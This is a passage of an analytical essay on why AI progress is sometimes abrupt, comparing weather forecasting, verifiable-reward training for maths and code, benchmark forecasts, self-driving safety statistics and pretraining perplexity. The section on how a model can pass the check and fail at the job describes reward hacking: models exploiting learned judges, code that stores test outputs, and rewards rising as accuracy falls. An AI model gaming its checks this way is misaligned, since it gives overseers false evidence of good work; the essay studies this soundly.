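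AI brought progress in weather forecasting about nine years early, which is similar to the estimates for AlphaFold 2 (about eight years) and Go (seven to 14). If the investment explanation were right in its simplest form, the figure would be much smaller for such a large field, so this result counts against it. The field's size may have made the change less abrupt, since the first AI models to win were only slightly ahead of the trend and the rest of the gain came over the next two and a half years.

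Forecasts had also been improving slowly. Pangu-Weather's error in the five-day test was only about 11% lower than the physical model's, but an improvement of that size takes around five years at the old rate.

### Data from the older field

AI models built on the work of weather services more than they replaced it. Moldovan and colleagues note that learned models mostly depend on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses for both training and forecasting. ECMWF's physical model helped produce both datasets. Without them, Huawei and DeepMind would have had to reconstruct 39 years of global weather from scattered observations before they could train their models.

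AlphaFold 2 also relied on publicly funded data, but most AI weather models depend on such data more, because they need a new analysis for every forecast. A fair estimate of their cost would include part of the cost of the satellites, weather stations and supercomputers used to produce each analysis.

This suggests that heavy investment in the existing method leaves less for a newcomer to gain, while investment in data can make a jump more likely if the existing method cannot make full use of it. Physical models gained little from a longer archive, so decades of underused records accumulated. Once neural networks could learn from these records, a team could catch up with a much larger field in a few weeks of training.

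AI's dependence on the physical model may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, an experimental system that forecasts directly from observations without a prior analysis. ECMWF is starting to run it in real time. If it becomes as accurate as the best current models, AI will no longer need the physical model, though it will still need the public network of instruments. Meanwhile, the older field keeps improving the training data. ERA6, the successor to ERA5, will cover more than 75 years, and ECMWF expects to publish the first part towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

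### A small field inside a large one

Few people had worked on forecasting weather with machine learning before 2022. Neural networks had helped with short-term rain forecasts, but their global forecasts were much less accurate than those of physical models. Bi and five colleagues quote a survey that said "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" before AI could outperform physical models. Their own paper showed that the survey was too pessimistic.

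AI weather forecasting improved extremely fast. Pangu-Weather could forecast up to 40 hours further ahead than FourCastNet, released earlier the same year, with the same accuracy. Physical models, at their old rate of improvement, would have needed almost 17 years to gain 40 hours. The jump surprised people who had judged AI by its past results, but most of it only brought AI level with physical models, so the best forecasts overall improved much less.

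Weather therefore fits the investment explanation better if the field is learned forecasting than if it is all weather forecasting. How the field is defined matters for general AI too. Choosing the narrower field after the fact would make the explanation hard to disprove, because almost any new method has few people working on it at first.

Later progress is a fairer test of whether crowding makes progress smoother, because many technology companies, universities and weather services now build learned forecasting models. If it does, the next gains should come in smaller steps. There is no sign of that yet. WeatherNext Cyclones improved on GenCast by 15 to 17 hours, which is at least as large as Pangu-Weather's original lead over the physical model.

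## Mathematics and programming with automatic checking

Mathematics and programming are a harder test of the investment explanation than weather forecasting is. A computer can check many answers within seconds, and the richest AI companies compete to train general language models on these tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that investment in AI data centres, chips and networking equipment made up about 0.8% of US GDP in early 2026. If jumps happen only in neglected fields, forecasters should have been able to predict how models improved in mathematics and programming.

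### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model first learns to predict human writing. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards then trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check, and rewards correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples of reasoning, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. Training repeated a loop:

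1. The model read a question and wrote 16 separate attempts, each with its working and a final answer.
2. A program checked every attempt. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also earned a reward for using the required format.
3. Training compared each attempt's reward with the average for that question.
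4. Training adjusted the network to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Each adjustment used 512 attempts at 32 questions. In 10,400 adjustments, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

In symbols, training changes the network's settings, *θ*, to increase

*J*(*θ*) = average of [ min(*wA*, clip(*w*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*) − *βD* ]

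where *A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*).

Here *r* is an attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts at the question. *A* therefore measures how much better or worse an attempt was than the others, and a correct attempt gets a higher *A* when fewer attempts are correct. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets an *A* of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

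The ratio *w* is the probability that the new network writes the attempt, divided by the probability that the old one did. Raising *w* for good attempts and lowering it for bad ones increases *J*. The "clip" function limits *w* to a range around 1, so changing the network too much in one step does not increase *J* further. *D* measures how far the network has moved from a reference version, and *β* sets the penalty for that distance.

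When all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about which attempt was best. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei similarly says that imitation is useful at first because it gets a model's success rate above zero. Models reach that point through earlier training on human writing, which receives much of the field's investment.

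### Answer keys, tests and proof checkers

A checker for mathematics can be simple. The model puts its final answer in a marked place, and a program compares it with the known answer. The program doesn't check the steps, so it also accepts correct answers reached by a lucky guess or by errors that cancel out.

For programming questions, DeepSeek ran the model's code on a set of test cases. Someone has to write the tests in advance, but the same tests can then check any number of attempts.

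Proof checkers are much stricter. A person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic and established results. It needs no answer key, so it also works on problems that nobody has solved.

DeepSeek could have trained another neural network to judge the reasoning, which would have covered many more tasks. It didn't do this for R1-Zero because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) also distinguishes methods that train against a learned judge from those that train against a program.

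### Wei's verifier's law

In July 2025 Wei, then at OpenAI, proposed a general rule about such training. According to Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, how easily developers can train AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Five features make a task trainable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
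2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only marking them right or wrong.

The first feature corresponds to a precise objective, and the second and third to easy verification. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a similar list in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He says an AI must be able to restart a task, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for each.

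Wei argues that neural networks learn most when they can take many steps with a clear signal at each one, which fits the training loop above. Wei also points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker evidence because, as Wei concedes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks would mostly be easy to verify even if verification made no difference to training.

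The word "proportional" also suggests more precision than anyone has shown, since nobody has a unit for verifiability or has plotted it against the cost of training. The condition that a task be "possible to solve" makes the rule hard to refute, because a defender can say that any task still unsolved is impossible. When a computer guesses a long random password from its scrambled form, it can check each guess instantly, but a wrong guess gives no hint about a better one, so practice doesn't help.

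Wei's claim is therefore a good rule of thumb, but not a law. Wei has also published the same text under the name "verifier's rule", adding that the rule doesn't predict how long AI will take to solve a problem. But in both versions Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five features within "the next few years", which is specific enough to test.

Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand. With an answer key, a program can instantly mark answers to a hard mathematics problem, and good tests do the same for code. As with the Protein Data Bank, somebody first pays to produce the answers, and many AI systems can then learn from them at little cost. None of the five features concerns the size of the field, so the rule predicts where AI will improve but not how suddenly.

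### Competition mathematics

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, a US school competition with 30 questions, each with a whole-number answer. During training, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about five correct answers to 23. When the model answered each question repeatedly and submitted its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Both results were well above the average for human competitors. The first version of the paper, in January 2025, gave the final score as 71.0% rather than 77.9%.

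The model also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Its score jumped after 8,200 training steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. Some of the improvement therefore came from using more computation on each question.

OpenAI's o1, which came out before R1-Zero, scored 79.2% on the same test, so R1-Zero did not put DeepSeek ahead of the field. But the field had moved very quickly. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in May 2024, had scored only 9.3%, so the rise of 70 percentage points took less than a year. The 2024 questions were too new to have a long earlier trend, so nobody can convert this rise into years of progress, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on several broader measures.

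Rivals adopted the method quickly. DeepSeek published its version, R1, about four months after OpenAI first released o1, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential". When many companies are competing, one can make an abrupt advance without gaining a long lead.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder than the AIME and requires written proofs. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* reports that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. That equals full marks on five of the six problems. People marked the proofs, so a simple answer key cannot explain the result.

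Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. The gain in 2025 was equal to one more problem, which was fast progress but not a clear break from the earlier trend. The 2025 result looks more surprising when compared with earlier forecasts. In public predictions made in 2021 and 2022, Christiano put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, came closer, though he also thought it unlikely.

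### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

FrontierMath is a set of original math problems that usually take a specialist several hours and sometimes several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point. Most problems are secret, and 43 of the 338 belong to an especially difficult group called Tier 4.

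Epoch AI released the test on 7 November 2024, a date recorded in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). The best scores since then are:

| Date | Best score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | Original |
| December 2024, with OpenAI's o3 | 24% | Original |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | Original |
| June 2026, with Claude Fable 5 | 87% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | 94% | Corrected |

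The rise from 2% to 24% was the most abrupt, but the test was only six weeks old, so there was no earlier trend to compare it with. A rough trend exists only from December 2024. Scores usually change slowly near 0% and 100%, so it helps to use odds, meaning solved problems divided by unsolved ones. The odds roughly doubled in 2025, from 0.32 to 0.69, and then rose to 15.7 by September 2026. At the 2025 rate, the second rise would have taken four years, but it took about nine months, so it came a little over three years early.

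Part of that lead comes from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed or removed 42% of the original problems because of errors, and every model's score rose. In the main set, 128 of 300 problems were faulty. If no model could score on any of those, the highest possible score was 57%, so the best model, which scored 40.7% at the end of 2025, had solved 71% of the sound problems. On that assumption, the 2026 advance came less than one year early. But models may still have received credit for correct solutions to some faulty problems, so the best estimate is that the advance came one to three years early.

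Forecasters disagreed about how fast the scores would rise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom followed AI closely. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd describes a separate panel that did much worse. Todd was more optimistic than most of its members, but he expected only 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

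Even people who followed the test in 2026 expected lower scores than AI achieved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison from autumn 2025, put the best score at 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. Around May 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* saw only a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%. The traders had not yet seen the corrected test, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, so the corrections explain part of their mistake.

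OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked for this. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so leaked answers probably do not explain the high scores. Anthropic's models made the same rapid progress.

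### Programming tests

The survey of 421 people also covered programming and related work. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems where a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
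|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Progress was fast on all three tests, but forecasters overestimated it on one, underestimated it on another and were nearly right on the third. This mixed record gives no sign of a general break in 2025, at least for people who already expected rapid progress. Half of the respondents thought AI would outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

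Todd's panel again underestimated progress. Todd predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year before that. According to Todd, the forecasts were low because AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between what the old and new paces implied, but the new pace continued.

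This suggests a lasting change in the pace of progress more than a single leap. Such a change is easier to prepare for because it shows up in the scores before most of the gains arrive, though it can still surprise people who expect the old pace to return.

### A computer-checked proof about fluids

School competitions and FrontierMath have answers that somebody already knows. The Navier–Stokes problem did not. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water, air and other fluids move:

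∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (thickness), and **f** is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side adds up the effects of pressure, internal friction and the outside force. The second equation means the fluid doesn't compress.

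The fluid's own motion can concentrate energy into smaller and smaller regions, while friction spreads it out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether friction is always enough to keep the flow smooth. If it isn't, a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Either a proof that blow-up never happens or an example in which it does would win the prize, and the example may include a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

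On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an example of the second kind. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If they all worked the whole time, that equals about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. A computer has checked the proof, so nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning or wait for specialists to read every line.

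Credit for the idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with extensive help from AI, that blow-up can happen even without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026) notes that both proofs have versions a computer can check.

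Almost nobody had expected such a result so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, 28 years after the proof actually came. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems besides Navier–Stokes.

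However, a survey estimate is not a trend, since a single theorem has no earlier scores from which to calculate a rate of progress. Many of the researchers had also probably never studied AI for mathematics. Two groups reached closely related results within about three months, so OpenAI may have been only slightly ahead of its rivals. Both groups relied heavily on AI, so the timing of their results does not mean that mathematicians would soon have solved the problem without it.

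The gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new ideas turned out to be smaller than Todd had expected, but it has not disappeared. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that in June the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right. MindStudio, a software company's blog, notes that GPT-6 Astra solved only two problems, or 3%, in a collection of open problems chosen by Epoch AI. The same model scored almost perfectly on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

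### How a model can pass the check and fail at the job

A check covers only what its designers wrote into it. Suppose a programmer asks for code to sort customer records and provides ten files to test it. A program could store the ten correct outputs and return them, passing every test but failing on any new file. A program that does sort the records could also pass, yet be insecure, too slow for a large company, or too confusing to maintain. Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, argues that people judge software by more than such tests, and that two people would write different tests for the same system.

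Tests can also reject good work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped trusting that benchmark in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

Cognition tried to measure usefulness more directly with FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026, which grades whether the people in charge of a software project would accept the AI's changes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Models had scored over 80% on SWE-bench Verified almost a year earlier. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the difference doesn't only reflect unusable code, but it suggests that passing tests is a good deal easier than producing work that experts would accept.

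A gap between the check and the real goal can grow during training, because the model gets more reward by exploiting it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that may hide things under tables if its reward depends on how little clutter is visible. The paper collects 26 cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, and argues that the newest general models still exploit badly specified rewards. Verma describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

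DeepSeek met this problem when it trained the full R1 model to be helpful as well as correct. No program can check helpfulness, so DeepSeek based rewards on a neural network trained to predict which of two answers was better. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use led the model to exploit them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid using rules alone.

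A model can get the right answer without doing the reasoning a problem was meant to test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of that reasoning. The rules allowed looking up papers, and a mathematician would have been glad to find this one, but the problem then tested something easier than its author had planned.

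Proof checkers leave the smallest gap between what is checked and what people want. They verify every step of a proof, so mathematicians only have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. This may be one reason AI has done so well at open problems in mathematics. In software, the hardest part is often writing down what people want, much of which only the users know.

### Jumps in a crowded field

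Automatic checking can produce abrupt gains even where many companies are spending heavily, so sudden progress does not require a small field. Competition scores rose from 9% to 79% in less than a year, and soon afterwards AI went from research-level exercises to a Millennium Prize problem.

None of the benchmark series shows a ten-year discontinuity. FrontierMath, the only one with enough data for a rough estimate, was one to three years ahead of its trend, a low figure partly because the field was already moving fast. Open problems in mathematics are a better candidate for a large discontinuity, but the evidence there is a missed forecast rather than a measured trend.

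One could partly defend the investment explanation by arguing that training language models with automatic checks was a small field before 2024, as learned weather forecasting was before 2022. But the new method worked so well because companies had already spent enormous sums on models that could sometimes solve the problems. Heavy investment then let rivals catch up within months.

AI also gained more where the automatic check closely matched the job. It advanced furthest in mathematics, where a correct answer or proof is most of what people want. DeepSeek's results were much weaker in software engineering, where, according to Nature Asia, R1 had not yet improved markedly on some tasks. Across mathematics and programming, this match seems to have mattered more than how many people were already working in each field.

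## Self-driving cars, a large field without cheap verification

Companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on self-driving cars, but nobody can check one in seconds, the way a computer can check a mathematical proof. Driving has no complete objective, no faithful simulator and no shared public test. If abrupt progress depends on the four properties, self-driving cars should have improved slowly.

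### No single score for good driving

A Go program only has to win, whereas a driver has to avoid crashes, obey the law, keep passengers comfortable and arrive in reasonable time, and these aims conflict. If a delivery van blocks a narrow street, a self-driving car can wait, which is safe and legal but may take half an hour, or it can cross a solid line to get round the van, as many people would. A car that brakes hard at every possible obstacle will avoid some collisions, but the ride will be unpleasant and the driver behind may run into it.

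A developer could combine these aims into one number, but would first have to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a slightly smaller risk of injury. Even on safety alone, there is no settled answer to when the cars are ready for the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes how cars released early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

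Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes its crash rates but uses a separate review with other criteria to decide whether new software is safe enough. A single crash total also hides large differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars have had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones, which now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Perhaps cautious cars stop when the drivers behind don't expect it, though the figures don't show who was at fault.

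### Simulated road users

The hardest part of simulating traffic is simulating how other people behave. A developer can replay a recorded drive, but the drivers in the recording can't react when the simulated car does something new. If it brakes earlier than it did in the original drive, the recorded car behind will pass straight through it.

A useful simulator therefore needs a model of how people respond, and any errors in the model affect what the car learns. If simulated drivers always give way, a car that learns by trial and error will learn to push in. Researchers still compete to make these models more realistic, whereas Go needed no such contest because its rules are exact. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites one of these contests, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge.

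Simulation is still useful for studying particular crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But once the software acts differently from the original driver, the simulation depends on an assumption about what the other road user would have done next.

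### The cost of showing that a car is safe

In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as the average human driver. Its chance of completing any one mile without a death is *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of completing *n* miles without one is *R*ⁿ. As *n* grows, a clean record becomes harder to explain by luck. To have confidence *C* that the car is at least as safe as people are, developers must drive until *R*ⁿ falls to 1 − *C*. For 95% confidence, that means

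*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers average about three deaths over that distance, and when the average is three, the chance of seeing none is about 5%.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to answer one question about one version of the software. A computer can score a finished game of Go in well under a second, and AlphaGo Zero took about a minute to play one. Playing one game after another for 12.5 years, it would finish about 6.6 million games, more than in its whole first training run.

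That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If one person dies, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock also point out that safer cars are harder to assess, because deaths become rarer.

The calculation assumes the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Developers keep changing their software, so strictly speaking each version would need its own 275 million miles.

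Checking for less serious harms takes far fewer miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

An accurate simulator would remove most of the time and expense of test driving. Driving 275 million miles at 25 miles an hour takes 11 million hours, which 10,000 simulated cars could complete in 46 days. The main obstacle is therefore knowing whether simulated people cause the same rare accidents as real people, rather than getting enough computing power.

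By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo says this is still too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths in the places where it operates. It reports deaths and serious injuries together. The miles also come from many versions of the software.

### Rival measures of safety

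Protein researchers could compare every group's predictions at CASP, but there is no equivalent contest in which rival cars drive the same roads in the same weather and have their crashes counted in the same way. Even the crash rate for human drivers depends on how crashes are counted. According to Waymo, US police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 if each vehicle involved is counted separately.

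Self-driving companies must report any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight, while human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with injuries and raises the human crash figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

Other sources use different records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state regulator, which counts every contact. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by the miles that all companies drove autonomously in California.

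| Measure | Self-driving cars | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymo | 0.01 per million miles | 0.21 |
| Crashes causing any reported injury, Waymo | 0.67 per million miles | 3.77 |
| Insurance claims for injury, Waymo | 92% fewer than human drivers | – |
| Any contact, Waymo in California, July to September 2026 | 6.0 per million miles | None available |
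| Incidents in a public database, all companies, 2020–2024 | 1.67 per million miles | About 2.1 police-reported crashes |

The last row is the least reliable, because the database includes near misses and incidents outside California. The injury and insurance figures both favour Waymo by a wide margin, and differences in reporting are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the figures apply to the places where Waymo chooses to drive. Its comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' reliance on roads mapped in advance.

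Comparing companies is harder still. Tesla had about 500 robotaxis in early 2026, according to Molla, but most had human drivers. If a person can prevent a crash, the crash record doesn't show how well the car drives alone.

### From desert races to paid rides

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three contests for self-driving vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant covered about seven miles of a desert course more than 140 miles long. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. In 2007, six finished a 60-mile course through a mock town with other traffic.

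For a while, these contests gave driving a clear score and a shared test, and most of the leading teams came from universities. Progress was very fast under those conditions, as the four-property argument would predict. But there is no earlier trend to compare it with, and the desert courses had few of the difficulties of city driving.

In 2009 Google started its own project, which later became Waymo. By 2015 its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over. They had been in 11 crashes, too few to compare injury rates with those of human drivers. Waymo did not complete its first million miles with nobody at the wheel until early 2023, according to Waymo (2023).

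The service then grew tenfold in under two years. Quartz reports 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 100,000 by August. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026.

Growth has since slowed, at least in California, where the September 2026 record of 357,000 rides a week was only 8% above April's peak. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Waymo's chief executives had hoped for a million rides a week nationally during 2026. In early November the investment-research firm Sacra put the national figure at more than 500,000 a week, though that may only repeat the figure from March. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026).

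Waymo alone has raised about $32 billion in funding and loans. Sacra lists $11.1 billion of funding by 2024, and *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports a further $16 billion funding round in February 2026 and a $5 billion loan in October. The total probably omits much of what Google spent in the early years.

### Ability or deployment

Waymo's growth since 2023 could mean that its cars suddenly improved a lot, or that the company started to use an ability it had built up gradually. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, favoured the second explanation in an interview with Fortune (2024), saying the milestones came "after years and years of investment".

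The crash figures support Panigrahi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles. At 271.3 million miles, the reduction was 82%. Mileage had grown 38-fold while relative safety had hardly changed, so most of the recent growth seems to be in deployment.

However, self-driving cars can improve while their crash rate stays steady. Waymo reviews its software before each release and expands only where it judges the cars safe enough. Driving in ten new cities as safely as in the first few is an improvement. The company also halted freeway trips for more than two months in 2026, so some of its cars' abilities are still unreliable.

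Other measures are inconclusive. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped a car about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Contacts of any kind fell from about ten per million miles to six between those quarters, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that the incident rate fell from 2020 to 2024, but chance could easily explain the fall.

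Progress from 2007 to 2023 is harder to judge, because most of the cars had operators in them and nobody published a consistent score. Ability could have risen smoothly or in several jumps, and without a rating like the one in Go, we can't calculate how many years early an advance came. Deployment was certainly gradual at first, since a little over 15 years passed between the last DARPA contest and Waymo's first million driverless miles.

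### Why the cars took so long

The slow progress of self-driving cars is consistent with the argument that jumps depend on the four properties, but also with several other explanations. Progress in a large field may come in small steps. Regulators can delay a service that already works, and Waymo needed California's approval in August 2026 before it could expand into Sacramento and San Diego. Companies also have to buy cars and prepare each city. Driving also demands extreme reliability, because a car that kills someone once in a thousand trips is useless, while a Go program that loses one game in a thousand is still a superb player.

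AI improved quickly in weather forecasting and mathematics, which are also large fields with heavy investment, so the size of the field probably doesn't explain the delay in self-driving cars by itself. Results in both fields are much easier to check than in driving. But testing a forecast on a computer also endangers nobody, and publishing a proof requires no permit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of easy checking from the effects of danger and regulation.

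A more realistic traffic simulator would provide a better test. If self-driving cars improved abruptly after its introduction, under the same rules and with similar budgets, the lack of cheap verification had probably held them back.

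## General-purpose AI models measured against the four properties

The argument's second premise, that open-ended general capability lacks the four properties, is hard to assess because the same general-purpose model can write a proof that a computer checks in seconds and a business plan whose quality nobody will know for years. Whether the premise holds depends on the property, and even on the stage of a model's training.

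### An exact score for predicting text

Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, has an objective as exact as the one in Go, because the text always contains the correct next token.

Researchers score these predictions by perplexity, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model reads a three-word text and gives the words that come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. For *n* words,

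perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*) = (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 4

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed this score as an industry-wide yardstick. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass a limit until they understand their models well enough. He did not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's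 chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI also published the losses of its own models on code kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose only from 37% to 47% as the models advanced from an early chatbot to new mathematics. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Although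 the loss is an exact score, nobody knows how to calculate a model's usefulness from it.

### Anthropic's reply

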